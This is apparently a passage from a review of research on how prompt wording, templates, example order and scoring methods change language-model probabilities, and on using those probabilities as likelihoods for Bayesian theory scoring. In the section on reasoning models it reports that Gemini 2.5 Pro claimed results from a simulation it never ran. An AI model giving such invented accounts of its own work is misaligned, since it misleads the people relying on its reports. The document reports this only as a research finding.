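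One worked example in the prompt usually made the model less sensitive, though by very different amounts. On MMLU, sensitivity to the template fell from 1.22 to 0.20 in Mistral 7B, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 in its instruction-tuned version. Second and third examples usually added little. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo was considerably more sensitive than the 1-billion-parameter one.

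### Which combinations of words carry the shift

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested many more models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. Their analysis starts from the log odds of the right answer, v = log [p / (1 − p)]. Log odds compare the right answer with everything else the model might produce next, so they are closer than a single log-probability to a comparison of rival theories.

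They then mask words of the question and options in every possible combination and work out what each group of words S contributes:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′), summed over all subsets S′ of S

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the log odds when only the words in S′ are visible. The contribution of a pair of words is v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither), the amount the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its words. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together point to a beginner, which neither word does alone. Qin and his team call these contributions interactions. The sum of all the interactions and the log odds with every word masked is exactly the model's log odds with every word visible.

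To compare two templates, the researchers rescale the interactions under each, keep those that are large under at least one, and average

| I − I′ | / [ (|I| + |I′|) / 2 ]

where I and I′ are the rescaled values of the same interaction under the two templates. This is 0 if nothing changes and reaches its maximum of 2 whenever the sign reverses. Model averages ran from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two.

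These figures exaggerate how much scores change, because two interactions can change in opposite directions and leave the log odds unchanged. The formula also magnifies small changes. The interaction of ten words combines 1,024 outputs with alternating signs, so if each output moved independently by 0.1 nats, the interaction would typically move by about 3.2 nats. Qin and colleagues found the greatest instability in the largest groups of words, and some of it may come from this arithmetic.

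The comparisons between models are more useful. Within a family, larger models were more stable, and so were nearly all the instruction-trained versions. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only part of the network, were less stable than ordinary ones. Adding one worked example again brought a large improvement. The results in POSIX are less favorable to larger size and instruction training, although when templates changed on MMLU, the instruction-trained version was more stable in three of four pairs.

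### The order of the observations

Order needs separate treatment because theory, data and template can all stay the same while the observations change places. If the observations are independent once the theory is given, the likelihood is a product:

P(d₁, …, dₙ | T) = P(d₁ | T) × P(d₂ | T) × … × P(dₙ | T)

A language model scores a list of observations by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each one, given the hypothesis and the observations already in the prompt. Reordering the list may change the individual probabilities but should not change their product, a property statisticians call exchangeability. In the Number Game, for example, "16, 8, 2, 64" and "2, 8, 16, 64" should get the same score under "powers of two". A model trained on many sorted lists may well score the second higher. This difference would cancel from the Bayes factor comparing "powers of two" with "even numbers"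 if it were equally large under both, but that isn't guaranteed.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran an early test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They used the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability, which says that the prediction for the next observation must equal the average prediction for any later one. For example, a drug trial might have results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model can forecast the result for patient 100 directly, or it can generate results for patients 51 to 99 first. Averaged over many sets of generated results, the two forecasts should agree, because the generated results contain no new information.

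Falck and colleagues showed models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the results of 50 simulated coin flips, had them continue the sequence, and compared the continuations with those of an exact Bayesian model. Over 25 further flips, most of the language models stayed within the range expected from the Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further flips, they left that range more often. When the prompt instead contained 100 draws from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the comparison.

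Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian. They show that the models they tested deviate from exact Bayesian prediction, but they don't report the resulting loss in nats. They also don't shuffle a fixed set of observations or put a theory in the prompt.

### What a single order costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, calculate the cost of order effects. Let b be the exact Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when it reads the observations in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over many orders. The divergence KL(b‖q) is the average number of nats lost per prediction by using q when b is correct. Then

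average over g of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J

J is never negative, and it is the average penalty for using one arbitrary order when the average over orders was available.

Suppose a coin is fair, and the model gives heads a probability of 0.4 after reading past flips in one order and 0.6 after reading them in another. The average, 0.5, equals the true probability, so the first term on the right is zero and J is 0.02 nats. But the log-probability of heads differs by 0.41 nats between the two orders, so a small J can accompany a much larger change in a single score. For small changes, J is about half the variance of the log-probability, so either can be estimated from the other.

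On MMLU, with eight worked examples in 16 random orders, Chlon and colleagues found that averaging gained only 0.0023 nats for Qwen2.5-7B. By the same conversion, the log-probability of the right answer typically moved by about 0.07 nats. The order of evidence passages mattered more. On 3,059 factual items with 3 to 60 passages each, the gain was 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which correspond to typical movements of roughly 0.46 and 0.14 nats per token. The size of the movement can thus differ threefold between two models of similar size given the same evidence. For Qwen, a few tokens of data could move a score by a nat if the errors had the same sign.

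Chlon and colleagues trace the effect of order to positional encoding, the numbers that mark each token's place in the prompt. When they trained small models on coin flips without positional encoding, the models gave the same prediction in every order. In models with an encoding, the worst order they sampled added 0.005 to 0.010 bits per token to the loss, compared with about 0.002 after averaging over orders.

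Stronger models still change some answers when the evidence is reordered. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models that read both text and images, using versions available in May 2026. They presented each item in six orders and counted it as a flip if any answer differed from the others. When the evidence passages were reordered, the flip rate was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23% for ChatGPT 5.5, 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 41% on average across all 18 models.

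Not all of these flips are due to order. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 20% of items when the evidence was reordered, and on 11% when it received the same order six times. The flip rate is also close to a worst-case measure, since one different answer in six counts as a flip. Across 26 combinations of model, test and type of reordering, accuracy averaged 62.9% with a single order. Choosing the worst order for each item after seeing the results lowered this to 58.0%, and choosing the best raised it to 67.4%. Paruchuri and colleagues also found that more capable models flipped less, though none avoided flipping entirely.

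A model with positional encoding need not show large order effects. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to make Bayesian predictions from examples. Ten shuffles of the same 20 observations barely changed its predictions, which also stayed close to the exact ones. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), models trained on human participants' choices were almost unaffected when earlier trials of an odd-one-out task were reordered. Models trained the same way were sensitive to order in a task about choosing between money now and money later, where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. Sensitivity is correct there, because shuffling produces a sequence that the experiment could not have generated. A researcher who scores a theory on such data should keep the original order, and should expect equal scores only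 for orders that the theory makes equally probable.

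## Why do equivalent prompts get different probabilities?

Equivalent prompts can get different probabilities for several reasons, some of which matter more for hypothesis scores than others. A few apply only to the string being scored, which in a hypothesis score is the data. Others apply to the condition, meaning the theory and template in the prompt, and some apply to both.

### Probability split among synonyms

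In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the splitting of probability among synonyms and showed how it can distort the results of a multiple-choice test. One of their example questions is what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", which isn't listed, is a more natural answer. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how the correct option can score lower than a wrong one.

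| Idea | Listed option | Other ways of saying it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | "whirlpool bath": 0.05 | "bathtub": 0.35, "a bathtub": 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Puddle | "puddle": 0.12 | "a puddle": 0.03 | 0.15 |

The model puts four times as much probability on baths as on puddles, but a test that compares only the listed strings picks "puddle". GPT-3 made a similar mistake when Holtzman and his team asked it for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

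Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition can change an answer. Let A be the total probability of the listed answers, so that at most 1 − A is left for their synonyms. The synonyms can't change the result if

1 − A < p(top answer) − p(second answer)

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined probability with "puddle" would be only 0.45.

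Listing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them. On MMLU, adding the list to a prompt with no question raised A, the total probability on the options, from about 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised A by 3 more points but accuracy by 12 points. With the list and two worked examples, competition between wordings of the same answer could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions.

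If competition caused most wrong answers, accuracy should rise with A. It did in two of the instruction-trained models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, where A and accuracy had correlations of 1.00 and 0.98 on MMLU. But the correlation was −0.84 in GPT-3 curie, which had only learned to predict text. Curie and another plain text predictor, OPT 30B, did best when the prompt contained only the question, perhaps because that format is closest to ordinary text. The change that reduced competition also put the question in a format these models handled worse.

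Surface form competition acts only on the scored string. Two wordings of a theory in the prompt don't compete, because the model computes a separate distribution over the data for each. Holtzman and colleagues tested this with questions about cause and effect. They reversed each question, putting the candidate explanation in the prompt and keeping the scored string fixed, as in a hypothesis score. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. With either explanation in the prompt, it gave the statement that the bar closed a log-probability of about −12.

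This is a single example, and the two explanations differ by half an hour. The scores are also rounded, so a gap of almost a nat could remain. Over the whole test, reversing the questions raised accuracy in four of eight models and lowered it in three, so competition probably reduced these models' accuracy only a little. The reversed sentences may read less naturally, though, which could hide some of the gain.

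### Familiar wording

Training rewards a language model for predicting human text, whether or not the text is true. The probability of a wording w after a prompt x has two factors:

p(w | x) = P(idea | x) × p(w | idea, x)

The second factor is how common this phrasing is among all the ways to express the idea. Suppose a model gives a true idea a probability of 0.8 and a false one 0.2, and the test uses a phrasing that gets 1% of the true idea's probability and one that gets 30% of the false idea's. The true statement then scores 0.008 and the false one 0.06. The false statement scores 7.5 times higher, a difference of about 2 nats, although the model gives the true idea four times the probability. ParaEval's best-paraphrase rule is meant to remove this advantage.

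Holtzman and colleagues scored each answer without its question, after a short lead-in, to test how well a model could do on familiarity alone. The largest GPT-3 model picked the right ending for 44% of HellaSwag passages but the right answer to only 11% of the questions in OpenbookQA, a science test. Guessing would get 25% on either test, so choosing the most familiar answer worked better than chance on HellaSwag and worse than chance on OpenbookQA.

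Familiar wording also matters in the condition. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each school math problem ten times in simpler, more common words and ten times in rarer, more complex ones. For each problem, they kept the versions with the highest and lowest geometric mean word frequency. They then used only the 738 of 1,319 problems for which three annotators agreed that both versions matched the original in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 63.6% of the problems in rare words and 71.5% in common words. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B also scored about 8 percentage points higher with common words.

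These differences are between extremes, so an ordinary paraphrase should matter less. The rare versions may also have been harder for reasons other than word frequency, because the instructions also asked for complexity.

The familiarity of a theory's wording can affect its hypothesis score only by changing the model's predictions for the data. If the model handles a wording badly, those predictions might stay close to what they would have been without the theory. That would lower the score of a theory that fits the data and raise the score of one that doesn't, so the Bayes factor between them would shrink. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't test this.

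### A weak signal from the prompt

Research on models' internals gives some support to the idea that certain wordings have too little influence. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They translated the heads' outputs into words and found that some heads produce words that name the task. After "The capital city of Japan is", for instance, certain heads in Llama 3.1 8B produce words such as "cities". Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or illustrated it with examples.

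Prompts that led to right answers activated more of these heads and activated them more strongly. When the signal was weak, a different association could determine the answer. For example, the model should have named Dodge as the maker of the Bluesmobile, but it sometimes named *The Blues Brothers*, the film in which the car appears.

To test whether the weak signal helped cause the errors, Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activity in successful prompts, scaled it up and inserted it into failed ones. This repaired some of the failures, so weak activation is part of the explanation, at least for tasks with very short answers. The heads' contribution varied widely, from about 10% of performance on some tasks to 90% on others.

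This cause acts on the condition. If theories work the same way, one phrasing of a theory could strongly influence the predicted data, while another could leave the model relying more on its default associations.

The effect of a theory's format is hard to separate from the effect of the words around it, even in a randomized experiment. In the 2026 study *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, a language model turns theories written in two formats into programs. Both formats contain the same statements, but the template words around them differ, so that wording alone could explain any difference between the programs.

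### Hidden states that move apart

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a more mathematical account of effects in the condition. At every layer, a model represents the text up to each position as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at the same layer, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀.

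Liu and Chu treat the remaining layers as a smooth function that takes a hidden state and returns the log-probability of a token y. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates such a function near a point by a straight line:

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

Here g is the gradient, which records how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. The dot product of two lists of numbers can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). This gives an approximate upper bound on the difference:

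| log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) | ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

If a model brought equivalent prompts close together, ‖Δh‖ would be small, and the bound would keep their log-probabilities close too.

Liu and Chu measured both factors, the distance between hidden states and the gradient, in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still tended to rise, as it did in all the models. By contrast, a ResNet image classifier they trained pulled images of the same class together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they scatter equivalent prompts instead of clustering them.

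The distances for ResNet and the language models aren't directly comparable, because Liu and Chu rescaled ResNet's vectors to length 1 but didn't rescale the language models' hidden states. Two ResNet vectors could be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 70 was possible only for the language models. Part of the growth in distance may come from hidden states getting longer. The product of distance and gradient is a fairer measure, since doubling the length of every hidden state would double the distance and halve the gradient, leaving the product unchanged.

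But the rising product doesn't show that the difference grows either. The two prompts have one final difference in log-probability, whichever layer the calculation starts from, so if the bound rises from layer to layer, it is getting looser. The approximation also drops terms that are small only when the hidden states are close together, but the main finding is that they end up far apart.

A large upper bound doesn't imply a large difference. If Δh is long but at right angles to the gradient, the bound is large and the estimated difference is zero. When Liu and Chu scored a random digit instead of the answer letter, the bound rose, but the actual differences between prompts were much smaller.

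The steering test is stronger evidence. Liu and Chu ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from an equivalent prompt, and ran the remaining layers. They then compared the output with the equivalent prompt's normal output. The table shows the average difference in the log-probability of the correct answer for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge.

| Where they overwrote the hidden state | Remaining difference (nats) |
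|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 |
| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 |

Overwriting the hidden state reduced the difference at every depth in all 11 models. Some of this reduction was guaranteed, because overwriting the last hidden state just before the output would remove the difference completely. The result at a quarter of the depth is more informative, since overwriting there already removed a third of the difference. The rest presumably reached the output through the other positions in the first prompt, which kept their original hidden states.

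Liu and Chu also report that, within each family, models with a higher average bound gave answers that were more sensitive to the prompt. Each family had only two or three models, so this is weak evidence.

They then compared kinds of edits and found that typing errors usually moved hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonym replacements. They attribute this ranking to tokenization, because a typing error can break a familiar word into unusual pieces, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Tokenization affects a hypothesis score through both the theory and the data, since the model reads both as tokens.

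Liu and Chu asked how much of the variation in a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

Variation in logits can be harmless to hypothesis scores, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Some of the templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, where a line break or further text would be a reasonable continuation. Only an effect that favors one theory over another would change a posterior, and comparing templates with questions doesn't isolate that effect.

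These results concern only the next token, while a hypothesis score combines the probabilities of many tokens. The models are also very small by current standards, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

### Should paraphrases get equal probabilities at all?

Researchers who compare how well models predict different languages disagree about whether paraphrases should get similar probabilities. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) used about 2,000 English sentences from news articles, each with four German versions by human translators. Two of the four were paraphrases deliberately made as different as possible from the other translations. They scored each English sentence and its German versions with small models trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. They called a result inconsistent if the English score fell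 between the lowest and highest German scores, because the choice of German version would then decide which language looked easier to predict.

This happened for 47% of the sentences with a separate model for each language, and for 51% with a single multilingual model. It would happen for 60% if the five scores came in random order, so the scores of single sentences gave little information about which language was easier. Always taking the German version that was easiest to predict gave an average loss (negative log-probability) of 5.89 nats per token, and always taking the hardest gave 7.23. The English average, 6.91, lies between them.

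*Apples to Apples?* objects that paraphrases are rarely equivalent. Its example, taken from *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025), is the pair "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?" The second question could also be about whether someone has a chessboard or whether a game would be socially acceptable. *Apples to Apples?* repeats the German experiment with two independent translations and no deliberate paraphrases, and it sums the loss over each sentence instead of averaging it over tokens. English was then easier to predict on average, even when compared with the easier of the two translations of each sentence. Including the paraphrases might still have reversed this result.

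*Apples to Apples?* agrees with Poelman and de Lhoneux that wording affects a string's probability. Poelman and de Lhoneux expect paraphrases to get roughly equal scores if the scores measure meaning. When the scores aren't close, they conclude that the scores also reflect form. *Apples to Apples?* still defends comparing languages, provided the comparison uses enough translated sentences.

Two paraphrases of a theory can differ in information content, which information theory defines as a string's negative log-probability, so the rarer phrasing carries more information. This difference alone gives no reason for p(data | theory) to change, because the theory's wording is already given. Suppose "divisible by two" is 50 times rarer than "even" as a description of a set of numbers. The probability of the wording and the joint probability of the wording and the data should then both be 50 times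 lower, so the likelihood, which is the joint probability divided by the probability of the wording, should stay the same.

A difference in meaning can justify different probabilities. If "Ana can play chess" implies that she has a board and "Ana knows how to play chess" doesn't, the first makes it more probable that she will play tonight. The two sentences then state different theories, and a model should give the data different probabilities under them. This is the part of the dispute that bears on p(data | theory). Such differences limit which sentences a researcher may treat as wordings of one theory, but they don't justify different scores for "even" and "divisible by two", which mean the same thing.

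## Is the fault in the model or in the way it is scored?

Many of the largest shifts come from tests that select an answer by its log-probability or accept it only in a fixed format. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods create much of the sensitivity they measure. They argue that models usually give equivalent answers to equivalent prompts, but rigid scoring misses the equivalence.

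### Grading what the model writes

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The conventional scoring method ranked the options by log-likelihood on multiple-choice tests. On open-ended tests, it used fixed rules to compare the model's answer with a reference, so "fifty years" earned only half credit when the reference was "50 years". In the alternative method, the model wrote a reply, and a second language model, the judge, decided whether the reply matched the reference.

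Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge shows the sharpest contrast. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. Twelve values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the intended figure is probably 1.7.)

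The ranking of models also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings under two different templates, where 1 means the order never changes. Both columns use the same models.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

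Some of the templates suggest why log-likelihood scoring did so badly. One includes an instruction to reply with "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so it will assign little probability to a bare letter straight after the prompt, whether or not it can answer the question correctly. A scorer that compares bare letters is therefore comparing replies that break the instruction.

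On MATH, the conventional method already recognized equivalent mathematical expressions, and it was as stable as the judge. Better training of recent models doesn't explain the improvement either, since the judge also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama 2 7B from 14 points to 2. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a similar fault in their own code. When they asked five small models to reason step by step, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line, and changing only the scorer reversed most of the drop. In the ParaEval study, the English and Spanish models tied once they wrote out their answers, which also suggests that the scoring was at fault.

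### Sensitivity that remains

Hua and colleagues also had three people grade the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this rose to 48%. Gemma 2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, but its result still depended on the template for 14% of the questions. Like the flip rates for reordered evidence, these figures are close to the worst case, but they suggest that the remaining sensitivity is not negligible for anyone who relies on single answers.

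A judge is also somewhat sensitive to the wording of its own prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials each. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. But choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking a reply against a reference, and Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge with a different judge. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that judges sometimes give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a changed verdict may not be due to wording.

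How much sensitivity remains depends on the task. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) had models from four families write answers to factual questions and to survey questions about values and politics. They converted different labels for the same option to a common form, which removes one of the scoring problems. For each question and kind of prompt change, they measured the share of variants that got the most common answer. This share averaged 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for survey questions. When the instruction was paraphrased, it was 0.94 for factual questions and 0.89 for survey questions. When the layout changed, it was 0.87 and 0.74.

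Reordering the options gave by far the lowest figures, 0.49 for factual questions and 0.33 for survey questions. The factual figure is suspiciously low, because a model that knows the answer should usually pick it in any position. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original letters, but don't mention doing so for reordered options. If they compared letters, a model that kept choosing the same option would count as inconsistent. Without this category, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so factual questions remain more stable. Asking how strongly some data support a theory may often be more like asking a survey question, since the model has no memorized answer to keep its responses consistent.

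Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the task mattered in a different way. When five models sorted news items by topic or judged the sentiment of single sentences, moving the instruction away from the text to be classified lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points.

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) reports the most favorable result for theories. Sun and Saparov gave models facts and observations about invented creatures and asked for hypotheses to explain the observations. If Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all "dalpists" and all rainy, the simplest hypothesis is that dalpists are rainy. Accuracy changed only slightly when GPT-4o paraphrased the stock sentences in the questions. As in a hypothesis score, the reworded text was in the condition. But with 100 questions per configuration,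 differences of a few points would be hard to detect, and changes on individual questions could again cancel out in the average. Dixon, who measured probabilities, also found that paraphrasing was mostly harmless, but that reordering the evidence was not.

### Generated answers can be the worse measure

Log-likelihood scoring does not seem to be the main fault, because models don't reliably score higher when they generate their answers instead. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. On the 30,000 questions of RedSage-Bench, Gemma 4 31B scored 86.6% by log-likelihood but only 45.7% with generated answers, while Qwen3.6 35B scored 59.2% by log-likelihood and 85.9% with generated answers. On 100 computer security questions from MMLU, Qwen scored 80% by log-likelihood and 57% with generated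 answers, so neither method was consistently better even for a single model.

Gaps this large were exceptional. The median gap over eight open models on RedSage-Bench was 2.8 points. Rigid matching also causes some of the trouble with generated answers, as Hua and colleagues would expect. One cybersecurity model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to equal the correct letter and 80% when the reply only had to begin with it. Scoring by log-probability doesn't require matching the reply's text, so it can be the safer choice for a model that can pick the right answer but doesn't follow the requested format.

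### Why better grading doesn't rescue a likelihood

On a multiple-choice test, log-likelihoods are a proxy for the answer a model would give, so reading the actual answer can be an improvement. Bayesian inference, however, requires the probabilities themselves, including those of outcomes the model rated unlikely. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 under one wording of a weather theory and 0.6 under another, a judge reading its answers sees "rain" both times, but on a dry day the two log-likelihoods differ by 1.4 nats.

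Hua and colleagues' defense therefore helps people who read answers much more than people who use log-probabilities as likelihoods. Part of it still applies to likelihoods, because format penalties that are equal under every theory cancel, and instructions about the format can reduce the penalties that differ.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much such instructions matter. They scored answers from five open models on four question sets, using the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 when the prompt was only the question, and 0.732 when it was the prompt the model had originally answered, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. For a single answer, a rise of that size would add 1.6 nats per token to its log probability.

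The prompt also changed how the answers ranked by score, so it did more than raise every score by the same amount. The chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%. Most of this increase appeared with an instruction to give a short guess, even without a request for a probability.

Hypothesis scores should move less than the scores of a model's own answers, because the data aren't the model's own words. When Kim and Kang scored the reference answer instead of the model's answer, the average fell by 0.458 after the full prompt but by only 0.048 after the bare question. The same reference answers therefore averaged about 0.27 after the full prompt and 0.10 after the bare question, which is still a large difference.

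### Asking for the probability in words

A researcher can avoid token probabilities by asking the model to state a number, such as "0.3", which does not depend on how probable the data are as a string. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on 191 hard science questions put to Llama 3.3 70B and found similar overall trends, but more variation in the token probabilities.

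Kim and Kang found that a model's stated confidence also changed with how a correct answer was written, and that it barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt used for the token probabilities changed whether they or the stated probabilities were better calibrated (closer to the actual rate of correct answers).

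In the small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested, stated confidence on the difficult MMLU-Pro benchmark was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One paraphrase of the prompt also reduced the share of Mistral 7B's replies that contained a readable confidence figure to below 5% on three of the five benchmarks.

The extensionality tests by Filbry and colleagues all used stated probabilities. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance that a conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". The log odds differ by 1.3 nats. Gemma 4 31B gave 20% and 10%, so the same rewording moved the two models in opposite directions.

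The violation rates that Filbry and colleagues report, above 50% in most cases, probably overstate the effect of wording. They counted any difference as a violation, and they sampled the replies with some randomness, so asking the same question twice could also give two different numbers. Some pairs are also not exact equivalents. One of the ten treats temporarily blocking a rule and striking it down as the same event, although a court can do the first without the second.

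Violations became much rarer when the model answered both questions in one chat, where it could see its earlier reply. This makes the numbers agree but not independent of wording. If Gemini had answered 3% to the first version and repeated it for the second, starting with the second might have produced 10% for both. A researcher could put all the rival theories in one prompt to make their probabilities consistent, but those probabilities could still depend on the theories' wording and order.

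### How closely reasoning models match an exact posterior

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models can work out a posterior from given probabilities. They invented worlds with eight kinds of protein, each with its own probability distribution over eight measurable attributes. The prompt contained the prior, the distributions and the results of up to six experiments, and the model had to state the probability of each protein. In the simple version, each experiment revealed one attribute, so the researchers could calculate the posterior with a formula.

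In a smaller example with four proteins, the exact probabilities for the two remaining proteins after one measurement were 0.967 and 0.033. When Gemma 4 31B had to answer immediately, it gave 0.643 and 0.357, which understates the log odds by 2.8 nats. When it could write out its reasoning first, it gave the exact numbers. Across the simple worlds, newer models with reasoning stayed close to the exact posterior however many results they received, while models without reasoning diverged from it after a few.

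In the hard version, attributes depended on one another in nonlinear ways and no formula existed for the posterior, so the researchers approximated it by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one example after two experiments.

| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
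| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini correctly decided that it needed a simulation, but then reported results from one it had never run. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced distributions with their averages and wrongly ruled out two proteins. Once it could execute code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about 0.014 of every reference value. Across all the hard worlds, executing code also brought its error close to zero.

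These results show that a current model can do the arithmetic of Bayesian inference when the prompt gives every likelihood as a formula. A theory written in prose usually doesn't include likelihoods, so the model first has to estimate how probable the data are if, say, "people avoid risks when they are tired". A paraphrase can change that estimate. Filbry and colleagues didn't reword the protein descriptions, so their test doesn't measure this effect.

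Their other task, a game of twenty questions about animals, comes closer, because the model itself supplied the likelihoods. Reasoning made the models' beliefs more consistent with those likelihoods, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, the researchers used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for models with it, so some of the improvement could come from the change of method.

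### What a stated probability costs

Rounding is the most obvious problem. In the Number Game, each example has a probability of 1/7 under "powers of two". A model that rounds this to 10% understates the log-likelihood by 0.36 nats per example, or 1.4 nats over four examples. Rounding is worse near zero. Each example has a probability of 2% under "even numbers", and a model that rounded to the nearest 5% would state 0, which would permanently rule out the theory after a single number. Asking for the probability of all the data at once doesn't help, since few models will reliably state a figure such as 1 in 6,250,000.

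Stated numbers also don't have to form a probability distribution, whereas the token probabilities at each position add up to one by construction. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. A researcher can rescale such numbers when there are two outcomes, but not when the data could be any of millions of strings.

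Reasoning makes a direct token likelihood harder to get as well. If the model writes a reasoning text r before it predicts the data, the likelihood is an average over everything it might have written:

p(d | t, w) = Σ p(r | t, w) × p(d | r, t, w), summed over all r

Scoring the data after one sampled text gives the data's probability conditional on that particular text, which can vary from sample to sample. A better estimate uses many samples for each theory, and the model must reason without seeing the data it is about to predict.

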